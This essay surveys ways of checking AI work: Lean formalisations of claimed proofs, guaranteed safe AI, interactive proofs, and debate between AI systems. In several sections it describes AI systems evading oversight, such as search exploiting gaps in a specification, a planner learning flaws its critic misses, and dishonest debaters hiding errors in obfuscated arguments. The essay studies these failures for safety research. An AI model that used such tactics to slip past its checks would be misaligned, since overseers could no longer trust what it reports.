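In October, Bastounis and colleagues raised a different concern, that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They compared Lemma 8.6 of the paper with the closest theorem in the Lean code. The lemma concerns functions on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and an operation N that takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction. Undoing N can make a function rougher, and the lemma limits how much. In the written version, the size of the result and its first m derivatives is at most a constant times the size of the original function and its first m + 4 derivatives. The Lean version requires the first m + 5 derivatives of the original function.

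The extra derivative comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both proofs break the function into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing N can multiply a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|^m. If the original function has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). The terms to be summed then shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum over all two-dimensional frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof requires one more derivative and sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Its bound is weaker because it follows from the written bound but does not imply it.

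This discrepancy is small, and a human formaliser might well have made the same change for convenience. A second discrepancy is more substantial. Inequality (10.19) in the paper bounds an effect of pressure in terms of the size of a velocity difference, while the corresponding Lean inequality also involves how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The written argument relies on a cited theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, but the Lean argument works differently and doesn't require that theorem.

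The Lean check is therefore not evidence that the paper's lemmas and arguments are right, and the paper needs the same peer review as any other. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found an error in the paper, and their comparison gives no reason to doubt the theorem. The Lean proof is complete and relies on its own bounds throughout, so it never needs the stronger version of Lemma 8.6. Hansen himself thinks that the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but in saying so OpenAI concedes that checking one proof does not check the other.

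Such mismatches are easy to produce. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty argument that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, which would help a user checking whether the theorem was true but mislead one checking whether the argument worked. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it is pushed toward repairing or replacing a faulty argument, because Lean would never accept a faithful translation.

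Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. They show that the task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer program can solve in general. This result rules out a translator that is right about all texts, including ones designed to be impossible, but it does not show how often a good translator will fail on ordinary textbooks. A mathematician can also still check one particular statement.

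### The Yang–Mills claim

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize Problem is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of several theories of this kind. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit (2026), quotes the announcement, which mentions quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". The announcement also presented the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks, as part of the prize problem. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new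 discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left the release to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross.

The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied with the pure Yang–Mills result, and released about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the formalisation matched the problem, but did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

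The code establishes that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, but only in a limited sense. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper released with the code acknowledges that the work proves neither a mass gap nor that the "infinite-volume limit" is unique. Mathematicians often construct such a theory by starting with a finite box of space and letting the box grow. They can sometimes use a "compactness" argument to show that the theories for some selection of ever larger boxes approach a limit, without learning much about that limit. A simpler case is the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. Compactness guarantees that some selection of its terms converges, but one selection converges to 0 and another to 1.

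Woit objects that the official problem excludes this kind of existence proof. The problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, rules out proving existence by compactness unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls it "simply untrue" that the result solves half of the prize problem. He also rejects the phrase "completion of the Standard Model", because the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

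Woit seems to be right about the wording of the prize problem, unless the code establishes more about the limit than his account suggests. His objection is not about whether the Lean proof is valid, and the result could still be valuable. Witten told Mint that it was a "very important milestone", although he thought a proof of the mass gap was probably far off. Jaffe, who wrote the problem description with Witten, was on the committee, so both have viewed the work favourably, whatever they think about the prize.

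The committee released the 1,147 pages in late November after criticism of the secrecy. Woit complains that its assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. But a kernel cannot check that agreement, and readers who only want to know what has been proved need it checked.

Getting the formal statement right is harder for Yang–Mills than for the Riemann hypothesis because the official problem requires constructing a theory, so a formaliser has to define what counts as one. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a July 2025 post to a Lean forum, presented 9,250 lines of code as a proof of the whole problem, including the mass gap. Washburn reported no gaps or added axioms and built the proof on his own framework, Recognition Science. Mathematicians continued to treat the problem as open. Someone who doesn't accept that the definitions describe Yang–Mills theory has no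 reason to take Lean's acceptance of the proof as evidence that the problem is solved.

### What a program should do

Experts can prove by hand that software behaves as designed, but this takes years. The journalist Cade Metz reports that startups such as &Truth and Axiom, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, are building AI systems that could do it in hours or days. But someone must first write down how the program should behave.

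A specification for a program that sorts a list of names must require that the output be in alphabetical order and that it contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. With only the first condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, and a search for passing programs would probably find it early. Any program that meets both conditions sorts correctly, however strange its code.

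Nobody has such a short description of everything a web browser or a hospital's records system should do. Metz notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application, so even verified software may behave in ways that let attackers in. Attackers can also exploit behavior that the specification leaves out. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that recover secrets from small differences in how long a processor's operations take. A proof that a program never outputs a password does not protect against these attacks if its model of the computer omits timing.

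Proofs about software can also depend on assumptions about the world outside the computer. The number that overflowed in the Ariane 5's guidance software could not have become too large on the Ariane 4's flight path. A proof that assumed the Ariane 4's range of speeds would therefore have missed the fault unless someone had updated that assumption for the Ariane 5.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Physicists often cannot prove their results from first principles. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) points out that most results in theoretical physics rest on arguments that the community trusts without rigorous proof. The paper sets out one such argument in Lean and states the physical reasoning as axioms. Lean can then check what follows from the axioms, but physicists have to decide whether to believe them.

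In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems that act in the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which people can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Nobody has to understand how the AI system chose its actions, just as nobody had to understand how Claude found its proof.

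Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the specification is that the water never rises above 50 metres. In the world model, the river brings in at most 400 cubic metres a second, and the gates can release 500. A plan to open the gates fully whenever the water reaches 49 metres then provably works. But if a storm brings in 700 cubic metres a second, the water will keep rising with the gates fully open, although every step of the proof is correct.

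The chance that the model is wrong can easily be much larger than the probability in the guarantee. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of a flood in any year is at most one in a million if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. They can then claim only that the probability of a flood is at most about 1%. A stronger proof would hardly change this figure, but further testing of the model might.

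Search makes the problem worse. An AI system that looks through millions of plans for one that provably meets the specification may find one whose proof depends on an error in the model. It may also find one that exploits an omission in the specification. For example, emptying the reservoir keeps the water below 50 metres but leaves the nearby town without drinking water.

In reply to some of these objections, supporters of the proposal say that the model can be cautious and allow for a wide range of inflows, and that engineers can monitor the river and switch to a simple backup controller when measurements leave the range the model covers. These measures would help a great deal with the dam, where people know what to measure and have a safe fallback. They would help much less with an AI system that gives economic advice or negotiates with people, because nobody has a reliable model of how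 a whole society will respond.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world, since models and measurements of it are never complete enough. This is a good objection to promises of certainty, but a weaker one to a limited guarantee about a well-understood machine, because engineers could combine that guarantee with testing. "Harm" also has no agreed formal definition, so a specification that forbids a particular event, such as a flood, is much easier to write than one that forbids everything people would regret.

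Since 2024, proving has advanced more than any other part of the proposal. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, is now co-chief executive of &Truth, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that AI systems can produce very long proofs quickly. Confirming that a model matches the world has not advanced as much. AI systems could also help write the models and specifications, but Meta's textbooks are a warning against letting other AI systems be the main judges of whether the result is faithful.

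### Specifications that people can still read

Some specifications, like the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, stay short however long the solution becomes. The two conditions for sorting are the same whether the program has ten lines or ten thousand. For a more complicated program, people can often write a slow, simple version and require that the fast one always give the same output. They then need to read only the simple version, though any mistake in it will carry over to the fast one.

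Some physical systems also have short specifications, such as the rule that a railway junction must never let two trains onto the same stretch of track. People can read this rule easily, but the proof also needs a model of the brakes and sensors, which engineers must test.

A specification's effective length includes all the definitions it relies on. Washburn's final theorem is short, but a reader has to work through his whole framework to know what it means. It also helps if the definitions are older than the search for a solution, as the definition of the zeta function was.

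Broad social goals rarely meet these conditions. "Reduce poverty without seriously harming anyone" is a short sentence, but a formal version would have to define poverty and harm and include a model of the economy. A short formal version would leave out much of what people care about, while one that tried to include everything could become as hard to survey as the AI system's own reasoning.

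## Problems whose answers are cheaper to check than to find

When people can state exactly what they want, they can sometimes test an answer directly instead of formally proving it right. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand, for example, takes a while, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives a larger example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

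A problem has a verification asymmetry when checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Complexity theorists study such problems under the name NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Suppose a university wants to know whether it can fit 300 exams into 15 time slots without giving any student two exams at once. If it can, a working timetable is the evidence, and a clerk can check it against the lists of students. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this.

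Optimising answers to pass the check does no harm in these cases. An AI system could try a billion wrong pairs of factors, and multiplying them would rule out every one.

### Freivalds's test

Some answers are so large that even checking them exactly takes a lot of computation, but a randomized check can take little. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a randomized check for matrix products. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. If A and B are both 1,000 by 1,000, the standard method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in all.

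Suppose an AI system returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. Freivalds's test works like this:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two final columns are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects C. It also rejects C if r is (0, 1). If r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), C passes because the column with the error is multiplied by zero.

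A wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C has an error in some row and column. That error is included in the row's total error if the coin for its column gives 1, and left out if the coin gives 0. Whatever the other coins give, these two outcomes produce different totals, so at most one can be zero. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 rounds, each with fresh coin flips, is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, far fewer than a billion.

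This bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one found by searching for matrices that pass. With the 1% check described earlier, a system that made 500 attempts almost always got a wrong answer through. With 20 rounds of Freivalds's test, the chance that at least one of 500 wrong answers passes is at most about one in 2,000, and 20 more rounds reduce it to about one in two billion. Each round halves the risk even against a deliberate search, whereas an extra proof checker adds only a fixed amount to the work an attacker must do.

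The coin flips must stay hidden from the system until it has committed to an answer. If it had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand in the small example, it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass the check. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because rounding can make two equal columns look different or hide a small error.

### Interactive proofs

Freivalds's test requires only an answer from the AI system, but an interactive proof also requires it to respond to questions. The verifier, a fast program with a source of random numbers, questions an untrusted prover that may have unlimited computing power. The proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most some small probability, called the soundness error.

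The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, is an interactive proof for sums with too many terms to add up. For example, a prover claims that the values of the polynomial g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y add up to 11 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. The verifier could add these four values (0, 3, 2 and 6) directly, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values. Both parties work modulo 101, replacing any number above 100 with its remainder after division by 101.

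1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which works out to x² + 4x + 3.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random value for x between 0 and 100, say 5, and computes s(5) = 48.
3. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48. It sends g(5, y), which is 28y + 10.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 38, add up to 48. It picks a random value for y, say 2, and gets 28 × 2 + 10 = 66.
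5. The verifier computes g(5, 2) from the original formula. The result is 50 + 10 + 6 = 66, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. The true s(x) would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as x² + 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 9. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two points, so unless the verifier happens to pick one of those points out of 101, the prover has to defend another false claim. With x = 5, it has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 53, when the true value is 48. In the second round, too, at most two of the 101 points would let the prover escape. If the verifier picks none of these points in either round, the last check exposes the prover, because the verifier computes that value itself.

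The soundness error is therefore at most 2 × 2/101, or about 4%. The general bound is the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field (the set of numbers in use, here 0 to 100). With 100 variables, degree 2 and a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers, the error is below one in 10¹⁶.

Adi Shamir used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes problems where the answer is that something doesn't exist, such as a timetable without clashes for the university's exams. One can write a polynomial that equals 1 for each timetable without clashes and 0 for each timetable with a clash. Summing it over all possible timetables gives the number that work. If the field is larger than the number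 of possible timetables, a prover can use sum-check to convince the clerk that this number is zero, even though the clerk could never check every timetable.

The theorem places no limit on the prover's work, and in the exam example the prover may have to deal with 15³⁰⁰ possible timetables. The question must also be stated mathematically, so that the verifier can compute the polynomial at a random point. If answering it involves human judgment, there is no formula to turn into a polynomial.

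This gap is one reason researchers became interested in debate between two AI systems, which can handle such questions in theory. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) looks for ways to manage with a single prover. It cites a proof that no method works for every computation that consults human judgment, since the result may depend on every answer, and the verifier would then have to check them all. But it constructs interactive proofs for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change, so the verifier can spot-check the answers instead. If more than 1% of the prover's reported human judgments are false, a random sample of 500 will miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time, whether there are ten thousand judgments or ten million.

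Chen and colleagues give the example of checking a long legal contract, where people must judge whether each passage is correct. This is a good example of a task that is too long for one reader, but a doubtful example of one that tolerates some mistaken judgments, because a single bad clause can ruin a contract. They suggest making the task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, which helps only if people don't all make the same mistake.

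*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines another assumption, that the verifier carries out each check perfectly. A person reviewing an AI system's answer may make mistakes. More rounds of checking make up for occasional, independent mistakes, but if the reviewer misunderstands the question, the same wrong answer may pass every round.

### Models that prove their own answers

A high average score doesn't show whether a model's answer to a particular question is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. Humans write the verifier and prove that its soundness error, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, is small for every question and every possible prover, even one with access to the verifier's code. The model only has to succeed often, so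 it may fail to prove some of its right answers.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, 3 and −2, such that 30 × 3 + 42 × (−2) = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A wrong answer can therefore never pass, so the soundness error is zero.

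The model was a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 6.3 million adjustable settings. Amit and colleagues trained it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
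| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, more than a third of the answers were right but unproved, and a user could not tell them from the few wrong ones. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's method for finding the divisor helped most, and took 100,000 training steps compared with four million for the reward method.

The reward method optimises directly against the check, but this is harmless here because no wrong answer can pass. The experiment is a toy, since any computer can find these divisors quickly without a neural network. Each new ability would also need its own model and verifier.

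Training on rewards from automatic verifiers has since become common. Amit and colleagues trace one widely used version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to their method, and list later uses in medicine and robotics. The guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to these uses. For instance, when a set of software tests serves as the verifier, a faulty program may pass every test, and training can then favour the fault.

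*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to learn a verifier from examples when nobody knows how to write one. The method starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, discards any that reject a correct example, and accepts new reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. If the set includes a perfect verifier, the method never accepts a faulty chain of reasoning. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates, which would be enormous for a neural network. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also studies learned verifiers, so that people needn't write each one by hand, but a learned verifier has no proven bound on its errors without an argument like the one in the 2025 paper.

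### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program. But as alignment researcher Jan Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, they can much more easily judge whether a bug is real once an AI system has shown it to them. Whoever reports a security hole may be able to prove it is real by demonstrating the attack.

It is much harder to confirm that a program has no security holes than to check that its features work. A reviewer who tries ten attacks without success has learned only about those ten. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a website like Instagram as an example of verification asymmetry, since engineers need years to build it but people can quickly check whether it works properly. Users can bear this out for a feature like posting a photo, but they can't tell by using the site whether a stranger could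 steal its passwords.

One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, just as one timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable is possible. Proving that there are no flaws means ruling out everything that might go wrong. Interactive proofs can do this for mathematical questions. *iSMC* (2026), for example, is a program that checks whether a system's design meets a formal requirement and certifies its results interactively. But nobody can express "this plan for reforming the hospital will not cause serious harm" as a polynomial. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if there is no message, reading the plan won't easily show that.

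People could ask an AI critic to report flaws in a plan written by an AI planner, fix each one, and stop when the critic finds no more. How strongly this suggests that the plan is sound depends on which flaws the critic tends to miss. If developers train the planner on plans that the critic passes, the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that the critic misses, and its approval will be much weaker evidence.

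### Late effects and expert judgment

A government that adopts an AI system's plan for pensions may have to wait 30 years to see how it turns out, and by then it will be hard to separate the plan's effects from those of other events. Officials can check earlier signs, such as the cost in the first five years. But a search for plans that look good after five years will favour plans that push costs into later years.

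Other work gives results at once, but only experts can judge their value. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' work.

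The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both graders rejected their papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped with its task, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "huge leap".

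Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so these scores may soon be out of date. The effort needed to produce them will probably change more slowly. Grading took days of work by people who had already spent months on the same question, so the study covered only two papers. Judging the papers still took less effort than writing them, but far more than a split-second multiplication.

Ordinary peer review takes less effort but is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances.

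AI reviewers might make expert judgment easier to get. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the human graders' objections. However, both papers were bad, so a tool that rejects everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the tool recognizes bad papers or would reject any paper. To find out, someone would have to try it on good papers too.

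### The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how generally answers are easier to check than to find. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of AI debate, the view that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks this view explains why Christiano expects people to be able to hand much of alignment research over to AI systems. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike similarly calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle that also holds for alignment research.

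Wentworth replies that the principle comes from problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A customer can avoid this problem, though, by refusing any program that doesn't come with a proof that it stops. Similarly, a stranger would struggle to show that the product of two large primes has exactly two prime factors, but whoever made it can hand over the primes. People can often make an answer easier to check than to find by demanding evidence along with it.

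His better example is a company where 100 workers each build one part of a product. The product works only if every part does, and repeatedly testing the whole product would cost too much. It fails at launch, and a worker who built one connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether the connector was at fault. The workers are all honest and agree on what the product should do, but they lack the information to answer that question, and getting it would be another large and expensive project.

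Security holes are the best example on the other side. A commenter who defends the principle in the thread under Wentworth's earlier post grants that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but asks for a single vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm after someone had pointed it out. Entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code did not qualify, because laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once they knew where to look. The opposing reply is that people would rarely notice such vulnerabilities even if they were common. That is fair for flaws that nobody could ever confirm. But if flaws become harder to confirm as their makers become more skilled, some should take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and researchers could look for those.

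Part of the disagreement is about what the principle says. Wentworth thinks most things in his house, from the fridge to the desk chair, have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Defenders answer that choosing a fridge is still far easier than building one. This is true, but a check can be easier than the work itself and still not be good enough to warrant trust. If an AI system does work that would take human experts 10,000 years, and checking it is 100 times easier, the check still takes a century of expert time.

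Experience in other fields may also be a poor guide. Christiano himself notes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that researchers often pick problems because they look tractable, whereas people work on alignment because it is important. Some alignment work will be easy to check, such as a report that a monitoring program has a flaw. But a claim that a new training method will never produce a system that turns harmful years later combines two of the hardest things to check, the absence of a flaw and a delayed effect.

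## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

People can often confirm a flaw in an answer once it is pointed out, but someone has to find it first and want to report it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving this job to a second AI system that wins by exposing the first one's mistakes.

Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Developers train the systems to win by having copies of the same model debate each other. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses, so a debate follows a single thread and never covers everything relevant to the question. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can count the score after two copies of the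 program have finished the game.

Suppose a city has a 900-page contract with a bus company and wants to know whether it may cancel without paying a penalty. One AI system, Alice, answers that it may, because the contract allows this if more than 10% of buses run late two years in a row, and that has happened. A second system, Bob, accepts the rule but argues that Alice's figures include days with roadworks, which don't count, and that only 9% of buses were late on the other days. Alice replies that roadworks days count if the city gave notice, as it always did. Bob then shows the judge a sentence on page 212 that excludes roadworks days whether or not the city gave notice. The judge reads it and decides for Bob.

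The judge has read one sentence out of 900 pages and is relying on Alice to quote any later clause that overrides it. The judge also needs to know that the quotation is real, which a simple program can confirm. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the debaters cannot lie about the passages they reveal.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. After training, a system can answer questions without debating them. Its users then have to trust that training made it honest, whereas someone who watches a debate about their own question can also weigh the arguments.

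### Why a limited judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast program. If one system gives the program evidence to check, it can handle problems in NP, such as the exam timetable. If a second system can object to the evidence, the program can also handle questions of the form "is there a move for White that wins whatever Black replies?" Each further round allows questions with one more "is there" or "whatever". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs cover.

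One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, claiming 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob points to the second figure, which should be 10. Alice splits it into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob again picks the false figure. After four more splits, Alice has to claim that a particular number is prime when it isn't, perhaps 100 itself. The judge only has to add up her figures and check that one number. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 splits, although nobody could go through all the numbers.

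Debate requires only a judge who can settle the small question left at the end, which can call for human judgment, whereas the sum-check protocol requires a formula. Debate may also take little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and argues that very little is enough even for complex tasks.

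Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because it means that Bob always knows which of Alice's figures is false. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested by experiment in any given setting. The claim is plausible, because a liar has to defend every step while the opponent needs to find only one bad step, but it fails if the opponent can't find that step.

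### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-argument problem and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Bob can quickly discover that she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice supports her claim by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and asserting that each range contains no actual factor. At least one assertion is false, but nobody can tell which without factoring the number, and neither system can do that. If the rules require Bob to challenge one of the ten, he has to guess,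 and then guess again when Alice divides that range further.

Bob could refute this claim by showing the judge the result of a fast test. In other subjects, though, he may have good reasons to reject a conclusion but be unable to turn them into an argument the judge would accept. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct.

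In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computing even if a dishonest opponent has vastly more. The debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest opponent can then check every step and point to a bad one, so the human has to judge only that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that a debater who wrote a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be impossible, because an AI system may reach a result by a fairly short computation while the version that a human could judge is too long for any system to write out.

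The newer protocol doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is and no longer has to find the false one. Alice picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example of the 2,000-digit number, Bob can give each of the ten assertions a probability of 90%, which allows for one of them to be false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot show that any of his probabilities is wrong, and her argument fails.

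Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing than the prover uses. An honest prover has a harder task because it must be able to solve its own subproblems and its argument must be stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to hold and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, those estimates imply one false step on average, and the prover gains very little by proving that one of the probabilities should have been 100%. An argument based on 1,000 software tests is more stable if its conclusion would still hold after a few failures.

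The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. This seems reasonable for questions that depend on many imprecise human judgments. For other questions, it is a serious restriction, although people can use proof checkers for some of the long, delicate arguments it rules out.

The first version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

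Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play the prover and the estimator. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, not just to scale. But their models had only one to eight billion parameters and often split claims into subclaims that had little to do with the originals. They do not consider the result a refutation of the protocol, which they did not test on obfuscated arguments.

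### Gains from text the judge cannot see

In many of the early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues had two debaters argue about which handwritten digit an image showed, by revealing single pixels to the judge, a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later researchers often used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of several thousand words. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges human-written debates of one or two turns and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates between skilled humans, who could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues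 for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% with no help. AI judges reached 76% with debate and 48% without help. Accuracy also rose when the debaters became more persuasive.

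Consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael noted that Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant was wrong half the time, such a judge is right little more than half the time. A follow-up experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win. Debate was still the only method with which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

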